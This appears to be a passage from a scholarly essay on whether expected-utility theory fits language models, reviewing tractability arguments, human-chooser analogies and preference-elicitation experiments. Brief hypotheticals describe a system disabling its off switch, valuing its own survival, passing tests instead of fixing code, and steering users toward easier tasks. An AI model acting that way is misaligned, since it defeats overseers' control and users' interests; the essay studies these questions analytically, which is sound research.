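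Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that an as-if model doesn't avoid this difficulty, even though it doesn't claim that anybody does the calculation. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford had argued that such a model of people does avoid it, comparing people to birds, which fly without knowing any aerodynamics. Van Rooij and colleagues consider five things that "as if" could mean here and reject each as a solution. The behaviour might not come from computation at all, or it might come from computation that looks nothing like the formulas of decision theory. Evolution or learning might have done the difficult computation beforehand. Or people might use rules of thumb, or methods that only approximate the best answer.

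Bales explains why the difficulty affects behaviour as well as calculation. If an agent always chose as if it were maximizing, its choices would reveal the solutions to the hard problems, so it must have solved them in some way. Birds are not a counterexample, because there is no reason to think that flying requires solving an intractable problem. Van Rooij and colleagues report that claims that soap bubbles solve such a problem (finding the shortest network that joins a set of points) have not held up.

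Training is a finite computation, so it can't prepare an exact answer for every one of an astronomical number of situations. This counts against the suggestion that training did the difficult computation beforehand, which is the most tempting of the five for a neural network. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that theorists should revise an intractable model instead of adding rules of thumb to it, which doesn't fix the problem. If a network follows a rule of thumb that sometimes picks a worse option than a maximizer would, the rule describes the network better than expected-utility maximization does.

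These results are less damaging than they may sound, because they concern the hardest cases of a problem and a system may mostly face easy ones. Bales also notes that maximizing becomes feasible if an agent represents the world coarsely enough. If our planner bundles its 60 decisions into 10 packages and accepts or rejects each package as a whole, it has only 1,024 plans to compare. It will miss any good plan that requires splitting a package, but it can quickly find the best of the rest. If a system uses a feasible method that comes close to maximizing, Bales thinks expected utility can still be a good, though imperfect, model of it.

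Two plans can be close in value but involve very different actions. Suppose a system's best plan scores 100 and involves disabling its off switch, while a plan that leaves the switch alone scores 99. If we know only that the system always gets within 2% of the maximum, we can predict its score quite well, but not what it will do about the switch. An argument about the best plan therefore doesn't automatically apply to a system whose plans are only nearly the best.

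### When a network earns the description

Before looking at the choices that will test whether expected utility is a good model of a particular network, a researcher should write down what counts as an outcome, which utility functions and beliefs she will allow, and which situations the model is meant to cover. She can then fit utilities to some of the network's choices and use them to predict others, as experimenters have begun to do with language models.

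She should also test rival hypotheses that are no more complicated, such as that the network usually picks the first option on the list, or the one most people would pick. If a rival predicts the new choices just as well, the accuracy of her utilities' predictions gives her no special reason to call the network a maximizer.

If a researcher's model outperforms the alternatives, she is justified in using it to describe the network in situations like those she tested. A network might fit the model when choosing between holidays but violate it when choosing between shutting down and continuing to run. To apply the model more widely, she needs evidence that whatever made it work in the tested situations is also present in the new ones. It would help to find the same internal process in both, or to find that the network's departures from the model kept shrinking as she removed known disturbances.

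Bales doubts that any one model will be enough. He suggests that once we know what a system is likely to want, we might learn as much by thinking of it roughly as a competent pursuer of goals as by using the exact mathematics of expected utility. He recommends using expected utility alongside less formal ideas about goals. He would add game theory for dealings between AI systems, people and institutions, and perhaps predictive processing, a theory from cognitive science that explains minds as constantly trying to predict what they will perceive. He calls such models "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty".

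This is sensible advice, but a modeller can fool herself if she chooses among her models after seeing what the system did. With four models to choose from, her claims are nearly as hard to refute as those of someone who may pick any utility function. She can avoid this by deciding beforehand which model to use for which question. When two models make different predictions about what a system will do next, she can also test the system to see which to trust less.

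## The view that it is an analogy with human choosers

When we asked Ruth how she valued £40, she was one person with one budget. She remembered our first question when we asked the second, and she could spend whatever she won. The axioms leave these facts out because anyone applying them to people could take them for granted. Someone who applies them to a language model may therefore be relying on an unstated comparison with a person, and on assumptions that are fairly safe for Ruth but may be false of the model.

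The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that a model succeeds if it makes sense of the data, whereas an argument from analogy depends on how similar two things are and usually shows only that a conclusion is plausible.

### Hesse's positive, negative and neutral analogy

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid noticed that other planets orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in some cases have moons, as the earth does. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might be inhabited too. The philosopher Mary Hesse sorted comparisons like this one with three terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to John Maynard Keynes:

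- The positive analogy consists of the features that the two things are known to share, such as having moons.
- The negative analogy consists of the known differences. For Mars, we would now include its very thin air.
- The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar thing that the other may or may not share. For Reid, life was one of these.

A neutral feature eventually turns out to be positive or negative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which worked well for hydrogen. When physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, the neutral features proved negative.

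Counting similarities doesn't tell us how strong an analogy is. The relation "is the same colour as" between swans obeys the same logical rules as the relation "is the same length as" between lines, but this gives us no reason to expect lines to share other properties with swans. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two better conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected to the inferred feature in the familiar case, and no known difference should break that connection in the new case.

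Losing money gives people one reason to choose consistently. A shopper who keeps paying to buy back what she has just sold will have less money for rent, and she will probably notice and stop. This depends on one person owning the money, remembering the trades and needing the money for something else. A network has no bodily needs, but that matters only if nothing else penalizes it for waste.

### Five assumptions about the chooser

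The theory assumes a single chooser. A woman may be torn between two jobs, but she has one body and can't work at both at once, so her conflicting wishes have to end in one action. She may have different goals as a parent and as an employee, but she pays for both from the same bank account.

A language model first learns to predict text written by a huge number of different people, so it has to be able to continue anything from a sermon to a ransom note. Many researchers therefore think of it as something that can produce many characters, none of which is simply the network itself. Suppose it writes a scene in which two people haggle over a used car, with the seller holding out for £3,000 and the buyer for £2,000. If we attributed every line to one chooser, that chooser would prefer each price to the other. The two characters have sensible preferences when considered separately, but those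 preferences aren't evidence of what the network prefers.

Developers then train the network to answer as one character, a helpful assistant, and this is the character most users meet. This character may be consistent enough to have preferences of its own, but a user can ask it to play someone else, and it may drift out of character in a long conversation. The network itself might only predict what an assistant would choose, or training might have given it preferences that affect the choices of every character it plays. Researchers could look for such preferences by offering the same choices to many different characters.

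The theory's users also assume that the chooser persists from one choice to the next. Ruth does, because she remembers her choices and a penny she spends in the morning is missing from her purse in the afternoon. A language model usually starts each conversation with the same weights and no record of the others, unless its developers have added one. This makes it steadier than a person in one way, since it doesn't get tired over the week. But the arguments for coherence depend on memory and ownership. An agent can't apply Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has turned down if it has forgotten what it turned down. And if a network with circular preferences pays a penny in each of three separate conversations, the trader is 3p richer, but it is hard to say which agent is poorer, even though the user or company that pays the bill has lost the money.

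Developers can supply what is missing by giving a network a bank balance, a log of its trades and a shop to run for a month. Its mistakes in the first week will then leave it with less to spend in the second. So whether this assumption holds depends on how developers use the network as well as how they trained it.

The next assumption is that rewording the options does not change an agent's preferences. People often violate it. For example, they tend to prefer minced beef labeled "75% lean" to the same beef labeled "25% fat". But they can discover the mistake by eating the beef, which tastes the same under either label. A language model choosing between described meals has only the descriptions. It could well have learned to ignore the wording, though, because its training text puts the same thing in many different ways and raters may reward it for giving the same answer to each. Experimenters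 have begun to test this, and Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), cite recent work that challenges the idea that language models have stable preferences.

Preferences are also supposed to be about what happens in the world. A person who chooses a plum gets to eat it, but a language model that answers "plum" gets no plum, so its answer may show a preference about answers rather than fruit. Perhaps "plum" came first in the list, or seemed like something a likeable assistant would say. Reward models score answers, so we should expect training to produce some preferences about answers. Savage considered imaginary questions a compromise even with people. The method he learned from Wallis gave the person one of the things he had ranked, but nobody knows how to do that for a language model.

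This problem is smaller when a network controls tools, because ordering stock or deleting a file has effects outside the conversation. If researchers block one way of reaching a result and the network keeps finding others, it probably has some preference about the result. Even then, the researchers may misidentify that preference. A network that keeps rewriting a program until it passes its tests might be aiming at a working program or only at passing the tests.

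Savage's version of the theory separates beliefs from desires. In his example, a man betting on which of two eggs is good should pick the same egg whether the prize is one dollar or a thousand. People don't always keep beliefs and desires apart, since they sometimes believe what they would like to be true, but they usually change their minds when they meet clear evidence against it.

A language model expresses both beliefs and preferences by producing text, and developers may have used the same reward model to score both. If raters like encouragement, the network may tell a user that his restaurant will probably succeed. It might be too optimistic about restaurants, or it might just favour encouraging answers. A network can also express a character's beliefs, not necessarily its own, as when it writes the diary of a man who thinks the earth is flat. However, next-token prediction penalizes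 a wrong guess whether or not anyone would have liked it to be right, so the network may contain much information that doesn't depend on what raters enjoy. Hadfield and Koh say there is relatively little work on whether AI systems have stable beliefs. Researchers could apply Savage's test by offering a network bets on the same event with different prizes, to see whether the prizes affect which side it bets on.

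### Sorting the assumptions

Using Hesse's terms, one could sort the five assumptions as follows, for a chatbot that answers unconnected questions and for an agent that has a budget, a log and some tools:

| Assumption | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| There is one chooser | Neutral | Neutral |
| It persists between choices | Negative | Positive, while the log and budget last |
| Its preferences survive rewording | Neutral | Neutral |
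| They concern the world | Neutral | Neutral, but easier to test |
| Its beliefs and desires are separable | Neutral | Neutral |

Most of the entries are neutral, which is a reason to run experiments rather than to reject the analogy. There is also a positive analogy, since networks, like people, choose between options and respond to information about them. Hadfield and Koh add that language models were trained on economics textbooks and many accounts of human economic behaviour, and that where they depart from the textbook agent they may show the same biases as people. They think there is too little evidence about AI behaviour to justify simply relabelling the humans in existing economic models as AIs, though they understand why economists might want to.

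A bad analogy can also be hard to get rid of because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, researchers guided by one may "construct… data that conform to it". An experimenter who makes a network choose between A and B a thousand times, and allows no other reply, will get a thousand choices whether or not the network has a preference. Even if the utilities she fits to those choices predict the network's later answers well, she doesn't know whether the utilities belong to the network or to the character it was playing.

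### Hanson and Yudkowsky on economic agents

In December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued online about whether an AI could suddenly improve itself and take over the world. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's analyses were full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only cheaper and more numerous. He wanted to know what would happen when someone started redesigning the brains inside the boxes.

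Hanson (2008), in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, found this complaint odd, because people usually accuse economists of assuming too little humanity. By default, economists assume that people live forever, have stable desires, know everything and make no mental mistakes. To a first approximation, he wrote, "economists can't usually tell if the agents in their models are AIs or human". Every workable model leaves things out, so he thought modelers should ask which omissions would mislead most in a given case.

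Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's treatment of AIs as economic agents. He replied that AIs are "more like economic agents than humans are", but that Hanson had left out their ability to expand their own brains and rewrite their own software. Hanson answered that economists have detailed models of how products improve, and that these models could cover parts of minds too. They disagreed about how quickly such improvements would come, but neither doubted that an AI would have a lasting set of preferences.

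Hanson's own list of ways AIs might differ from people gives some reason to doubt the analogy. He noted that AIs could copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds. In a later exchange he suggested that emulations, which are human minds running on computers, might be only mildly upset at death if other recent copies were still alive. For a person, surviving means that one body stays alive. If a company runs a hundred copies of a network and shuts one down, it isn't obvious whether a preference for survival would be about that copy, all the copies, or the stored numbers from which the company could start another.

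Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson preferred theories that hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking against data, and he wanted to test them on familiar cases before applying them to strange ones. Yudkowsky replied that the familiar cases often fit several theories equally well. Computer chips have improved steadily for decades, and this could be a trend over time or a result of how much thinking the designers do. These explanations lead to different forecasts if the designers are programs running on the latest chips.

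If people are usually careful with money, this could be because intelligent agents in general have consistent preferences, or because each person has one body, one memory and a limited income. Everyone in the data on human choice is fairly intelligent and also has those other three things, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. A language model can be very capable without having any of the three.

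In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky warned against generalizing from human experience alone. People are surprised to hear that aliens won't have a sense of humour, because every mind they know has one, but he thought only a tiny fraction of possible minds would. By the same standard, the prediction that a network will have one lasting set of preferences about the world is quite specific and needs its own evidence. Yudkowsky had such evidence for the AIs he expected, which would understand and rewrite their own code. He contrasted them with emulated humans, and asked who would trust "a giant messy undocumented neural network". Today's language models are also neural networks, so we can't assume they will be as tidy as the AIs he expected.

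### Zhi-Xuan and colleagues against the standard

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even if the analogy were perfect, expected utility might be the wrong standard for both humans and trained networks. The paper objects to a group of views it calls "preferentist", including that people roughly maximize the satisfaction of their preferences and that any rational agent maximizes expected utility. Much of the alignment research that Smart and colleagues surveyed is preferentist in this sense.

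They object that people's preferences come from reasons and values, which don't always yield a ranking. They imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. They suggest describing such decisions in three stages. She first judges each country by each of her values, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then acts. Describing her with a utility function means leaving out the first stage and assuming that the second always succeeds.

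This causes trouble for programs that try to infer what people want from what they do. Many of them assume that the probability of a choice c is proportional to

e^(β E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to perfect maximization. But the formula treats all her mistakes as noise, whereas real people make systematic ones. It also can't distinguish her from someone with exactly the opposite desires who always tries to frustrate them. Changing the sign of both β and U leaves their product the same, so it leaves every predicted choice the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would add the assumption of "resource rationality", on which people make sensible use of limited time and memory. A program could then treat a choice someone made after long thought as better evidence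 of what she wants than one she made in a hurry.

For machines, they start from Thornley's point that an agent can leave options unranked without accepting a sure loss. They conclude that rationality doesn't require a complete ranking, a question on which Thornley took no position. They agree with Bales that the disadvantages of full coherence can outweigh its benefits, and they cite a result by Camara (2022), which shows that for a large class of utility functions no agent can tractably make choices that both satisfy the axioms and maximize the function. An agent with such a function has a good reason to be incoherent, because it can approximate the maximum if it violates the axioms, but has to give up on even coming close if it satisfies them.

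They suggest predicting an AI system's behavior from how its developers trained it, from what will be economically competitive or survive evolutionary pressure, or from what it can feasibly compute, instead of starting from expected utility. They also suggest building systems that act like tools, with orderly preferences within each task and none between tasks.

This is harder than giving the system a separate reward for each task. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points an hour for formatting spreadsheets and 4 for fixing a difficult program, and it maximizes its total. It then has an incentive to talk the user out of asking it to fix the program. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant compare two courses of events only if the user gives the same instructions at the same times in both. It would still prefer fixing the program well to fixing it badly, but it would have no preference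 between an afternoon of programming and an afternoon of spreadsheets, and so no reason to steer the user towards either. They admit that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale, and that careful design might also make a utility maximizer safe.

More generally, they want developers to align a system with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, and they want the people it affects to negotiate those standards. This fits the many-characters account rather well, because we can judge whether an assistant is behaving as it should without first discovering the goals of the network behind it. However, their tool-like assistant still needs stable preferences about what happens within a task, so it avoids the demand for a complete ranking but not the other assumptions about the chooser.

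### What the human origin of the theory leaves open

A defender of expected utility can say that this history doesn't matter. Mathematicians developed probability to analyse games of chance, and physicists now apply it to radioactive atoms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an electric circuit whose voltage changes in exactly the same way as the speed of a block pushed across a frictionless surface. Hesse called this a formal analogy, which requires only that the same law governs both. If a network's choices satisfy the axioms, the representation theorem applies to it just as it would to Ruth.

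The theory might even fit machines better than it fits people. In *The Economic Agent: Not Human, But Important*, Ross (2012) notes that critics of mainstream economics usually stress how people differ from the agents in its models. But if the economic agent was never much like a person, a machine could be closer to it. People get tired, forget things and can't inspect their own brains, and engineers may be able to free a machine from these limits. People don't fully meet the five assumptions either, and economists still find the theory useful.

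This is a good answer to the objection that the theory can't apply to a network because economists developed it for human consumers, or because a network has no feelings. It also reduces the problem of separating beliefs from desires, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's version uses stated probabilities, though the network still has to believe them. Engineers can address the problem of persistence, at least in part, by giving an agent a log and a budget.

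But before we can check whether preferences satisfy the axioms, we have to specify whose preferences they are and what they are about. In the used-car scene, the seller satisfies the axioms but the network doesn't, and the axioms don't determine which of them to count as the chooser. They also don't determine whether the relevant preference is the seller's for £3,000 or the network's for lines that suit a stubborn seller. And if a network's answer changes with the wording of a question, we could still call the network coherent by relabelling the outcomes, as with the fruit trader.

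The axioms also apply to preferences at a single time. A network could satisfy them in one conversation and again in the next, yet rank every outcome differently. Knowing its exact utility function in each past conversation would not be enough to predict its choices in a new one.

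## Whether language models choose consistently

Researchers test whether a language model ranks outcomes consistently across conversations by asking it to choose between them many times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models this way and concluded that the larger ones have orderly preferences, which a utility function describes well. Researchers who tested newer models in 2026 also found order in the models' preferences, but with considerable disorder.

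### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika and colleagues tested language models' preferences with 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others concern the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. The researchers showed a model two descriptions, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer with only the letter. They swapped the order of the options and usually asked each question ten times. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 in several sizes. The main text counts 23 models, but an appendix lists 33. Developers have since released much stronger models.

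Because a model's answers vary, Mazeika and colleagues fitted them with a formula named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who studied inconsistent judgments in the 1920s. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). Whenever the outcome comes up, it gets a fresh utility from a bell curve with that average and spread, and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

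P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose a kayak has average utility 0.9 and spread 0.6, and a pet parrot has average utility 0.4 and spread 0.8. The averages differ by 0.5, and the combined spread is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, so the model picks the kayak with probability Φ(0.5), or about 69%. Halving both spreads would raise the probability to Φ(1), or about 84%. A program adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted probabilities match the model's recorded choices between described outcomes as closely as possible. The fitted averages are called the model's elicited utilities.

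Under this formula, the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time, so the formula cannot reproduce circular preferences and would fit a model poorly if its choices were often circular. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better in larger models. They also sampled sets of three outcomes and found that, in the largest models, fewer than 1% contained a cycle. A model choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, since two of the eight equally likely patterns of three choices are circular.

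This is good evidence of ordered preferences, and more than sceptics had reason to expect from a program trained on the writing of millions of people. But Mazeika and colleagues call preferences "coherent" if they are complete and transitive, which covers only two of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

They also tested whether the utilities depend on how the questions are presented, by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options, and putting long extracts of software code before the question. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed strongly correlated across all these changes. This supports the assumption that rewording doesn't change preferences, at least for these two models, though two outcomes of similar value could still switch order without much effect on the correlation over a long list.

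In another test the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, so the preferences carried over to a different format, but far from perfectly. (Whether elicited utilities motivate a system to do any work is a separate question.)

Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple formula applied to a network's internal numbers could predict its elicited utilities, and did so better in larger networks. They take this as evidence that the networks represent utilities. But the formula might also succeed if the network only recorded how pleasant each description sounds, which would help it predict text whether or not it wants anything.

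It is also unclear whether these utilities belong to the network or to the character it plays. When the researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those as Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce quite different rankings. The low rate of cycles shows that the assistant character chooses consistently, but the network may still have no ranking of its own.

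### What a forced choice can hide

Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how confidently a model chooses, and found larger models more decisive. But a model that may answer only A or B cannot decline to rank them. Someone who can't rank a life as a lawyer against a life as a clarinettist will still pick one if she has to fill in a form, and if she picks at random, she will look indifferent between them.

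Someone with no preference between a career as a lawyer and another career may be indifferent between them or may not rank them at all. If she is indifferent, adding £100 to the lawyer's salary should make her prefer that career. An experimenter could run the same test on a model by slightly improving one of two outcomes that it chooses equally often. Without some such test, a model's decisiveness isn't evidence for or against Thornley's claim that capable agents can leave options unranked.

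The letters labeling the options also affect the answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to choose, and they count such pairs as 50–50, which makes the utilities fit much better. This is reasonable, but the averaging would also record a model as indifferent if it had a weak preference for the kayak and a stronger habit of answering A, because it would give exactly the same answers.

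Utilities fitted this way can also make a mild preference look extreme. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such rates, they fitted the utility of N lives in each country with the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b.

If one Japanese life scores d higher than one American life, and a is the same for both countries, then e^(d/a) American lives score the same as one Japanese life. With the invented values a = 0.2 and d = 0.46, the rate is e^2.3, or about ten to one. But if the combined spread in Thurstone's formula is 1, a difference of 0.46 means only that the model picks one Japanese life over one American life 68% of the time. The rest of the ten-to-one rate comes from the small value of a, which means that the number of lives at stake has little effect on the model's choices. That would be a serious fault, but a different one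 from valuing an American life at a tenth of a Japanese life.

Mazeika and colleagues add that, when asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's. They regard its choices as the better guide to its values. One could equally conclude that the model is inconsistent, since its answer depends on how the question is asked.

### Gambles

An agent could rank all 500 outcomes without a cycle and still not maximize expected utility, because the ranking doesn't determine how it treats gambles. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They also added events whose probabilities the model had to estimate, comparing, for example, a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with wins by individual candidates.

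They treated each lottery as an ordinary outcome and fitted a utility to it from the model's choices. They then compared this with the lottery's expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. If receiving nothing has utility 0 and receiving $100 has utility 1, an even chance of $100 should have a fitted utility of 0.5. For both kinds of lottery, the average gap between fitted and expected utility shrank as models became more capable.

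This test is in one respect stricter than the axioms. An agent that satisfies the axioms maximizes the expectation of some utility function, but that function need not be the one that Thurstone's formula derives from the variability of the agent's answers. The gap shrinks anyway, which is the study's most direct support for the expected-utility description.

Violations can be common even when the average gap is small. In the Allais choices, suppose that $500,000 has utility 0.9 on a scale where winning nothing has utility 0 and winning $2,500,000 has utility 1. Gambles 1 and 2 then have expected utilities of 0.900 and 0.901, and Gambles 3 and 4 have 0.099 and 0.100. An error of a few thousandths is enough to make an agent choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as Savage did at first.

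### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

It is fairly easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) asked whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B.

They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. For an outcome about owning a generator, the versions might range from one that barely works to an excellent one. They call the original and its six new versions a ladder, and each outcome on it a rung. After checks they kept 100 ladders and compared every rung with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, with each option coming first in half of the trials. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each rung of one ladder over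 one statement. A curve passes if it never falls from one rung to the next better one.

The models passed on 59.5% of curves on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1% when it could reason in writing before answering. Six of the models took the test both with and without reasoning. The table also gives the share of curves on which a statistical test found that the model chose higher rungs more often:

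| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

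Reasoning raised the share of unbroken curves in five of the six models, by a lot in the GPT-5.4 family, and lowered it in GLM-4.5. Scores did not rise or fall steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an old and small model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, may make the small model more consistent, but they admit that it also makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

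The test is strict because one wrong step fails the whole curve. A model that gets each of the six steps right 92% of the time, independently, will produce an unbroken curve only 61% of the time (0.92⁶). A model with a typical score may therefore still get most steps right.

The test is lenient in that a flat curve passes. If a model always prefers a cure for some terrible disease to any generator, its curve is zero on all seven rungs and never falls. The model is consistent, but the quality of the generator never affected its choice. With reasoning, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves were unbroken but only 58.0% had a clear trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a clear trend in all six models. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from models settling firmly on one side of a comparison rather than from ordering the rungs better.

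### How far to trust the ladders

A model that fails on a badly made ladder may have done nothing wrong. If a better generator is also much louder, someone who values quiet could reasonably like it less. Ajayi and colleagues started with 146 ladders and had another language model, GPT-5.5, check them by choosing between pairs of rungs, putting all seven rungs in order, and judging whether each step changed only the intended property.

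The last check was inconclusive for 115 of the 146 ladders, while 9 passed cleanly and 22 failed. Ajayi and colleagues kept the 115 unless another check removed them, arguing that they should drop a ladder only on strong evidence against it. As a result, at least 91 of the final 100 ladders may include a step that changes more than one thing. Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and came first on the test, which may be a coincidence.

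The models' own choices partly answer this. When Ajayi and colleagues had the models compare the rungs of a ladder with each other, the models agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time on average. A model that prefers rung 5 to rung 4, rung 4 to some statement, and that statement to rung 5 has a circular preference, even if rung 5 is louder as well as better.

It remains uncertain whether models disagree with the intended order at exactly the steps where their curves fall. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning, such disagreements can't explain all the falls. It agreed with the intended order in 99.4% of direct comparisons, so even if all its disagreements were about neighbouring rungs, it would have reversed only about 2% of neighbouring pairs. Yet 41.4% of its curves fall somewhere, which means at least 7% of the steps on its curves go the wrong way. For weaker models, such as Ministral 3B,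 which agreed in 90.8% of comparisons, badly ordered ladders could explain many more of the falls.

Ajayi and colleagues also report that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and most consistent about life and species. They think the models are reproducing real human disagreement about the first two. This is plausible, but the final set has one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species, too few to support the explanation.

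### Why a good fit and frequent reversals are compatible

If a model chooses the seven rungs over some statement 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 times out of 20, respectively, the curve fails because it drops from 10 to 9. But the closest curve that never falls, which replaces both numbers with 9.5, accounts for 99.7% of the variation. Across all the models in the ladder study, the best-fitting curve without a reversal accounted for about 93% of the variation on average, though four in ten of the actual curves had a reversal.

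Position on the ladder also helped to predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held out. They took pairs of trials in which the model had chosen the ladder statement once and rejected it once. In about 92% of pairs, their fitted formula gave the higher probability to the trial in which the model chose the statement, compared with 66% after they shuffled the rungs. The utilities predict choices well between very different outcomes and less well between outcomes that are close together, as neighbouring rungs are by design.

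Even a perfect Thurstonian chooser can fail the strict test. Suppose the comparison statement has average utility 0 and spread 0.6, rung 4 has average 1.0 and spread 0.8, and rung 5 has average 1.1 and spread 1.2. The formula gives rung 4 an 84% chance of beating the statement and rung 5 a 79% chance, although rung 5 has the higher average. The probability falls because rung 5's utility varies more, and the model's majority choices contain no cycle.

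The headline score counts two kinds of failure. Some are harmless dips in the choice rate, and others are real circles, in which the model usually picks rung 4 over the statement and the statement over rung 5. Ajayi and colleagues note that most of the choice rates were close to 0% or 100%, and a fall from one extreme to the other is usually a real reversal. Harmless dips therefore probably don't explain most of the failures.

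The good fit matters most to someone who uses expected utility only as a model, because a network's elicited utilities can be used to predict many of its choices in the same format, provided the options aren't close. The reversals matter more to someone who infers from a system's competence that it will satisfy the axioms exactly. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but it was no more consistent on this test.

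The trend that Mazeika and colleagues found favours the prediction that more capable systems will be more coherent. But they compared chat models, which had all received further training after learning to predict text, so the trend can't separate the effects of intelligence and that training. Ajayi and colleagues included one network from before the further training, the base version of GLM-4.5. Only 10.1% of its curves never fell, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. They scored the base model from the probabilities it gave to the two letters. These are rarely exactly equal, so the base model probably had fewer flat curves, which count as never falling. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the consistency comes from developers' further training, as Smart and colleagues suspected.

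### The four axioms and unknown odds

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote a set of tests for each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they could reason before answering, and this held across model families and sizes. Together with most of the ladder results, this suggests that reasoning before a choice improves consistency more than size alone does. Tak and colleagues consider the models without reasoning too inconsistent to use in economic settings.

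They then studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. With reasoning on, it came close to maximizing expected money. A model that does this takes a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5, because the gamble is worth $10 on average. Qwen3-4B's choices switched sharply when the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum. Maximizing expected money is Pascal's rule, and it satisfies the axioms with a straight-line utility function. But a model trained on many textbooks may treat such questions as arithmetic exercises. It could answer every one correctly without having any attitude to money, in which case we would expect its choices to be less consistent where there is nothing to calculate.

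When a prompt told the same model to feel even mildly afraid, it stopped gambling entirely. Such emotional prompts reduced its compliance with the axioms only modestly, so they changed what it chose much more than how consistently it chose.

Qwen3-4B also showed ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. When Tak and colleagues offered it a bet with a 50% chance of winning and another with the same prize but unknown odds, it nearly always chose the first.

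To see why this conflicts with Savage's theory, imagine two urns of red and black balls. The first is half red and half black, and you don't know the mix in the second. If you prefer the first urn when drawing red wins a prize, then on Savage's account you must think the chance of red in the second is below 50%. If you also prefer the first urn when drawing black wins, you must think the same about black. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%. No probabilities fit both choices, whatever the prize is worth to you.

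A single choice of the known bet doesn't prove a violation. The model might assign some probability to the unknown bet being rigged, or it might be indifferent and tend to pick the familiar option. A better test would switch the winning colour and check whether the model still avoids the unknown bet. However, Tak and colleagues worded the question neutrally, and such a strong preference is hard to explain as indifference.

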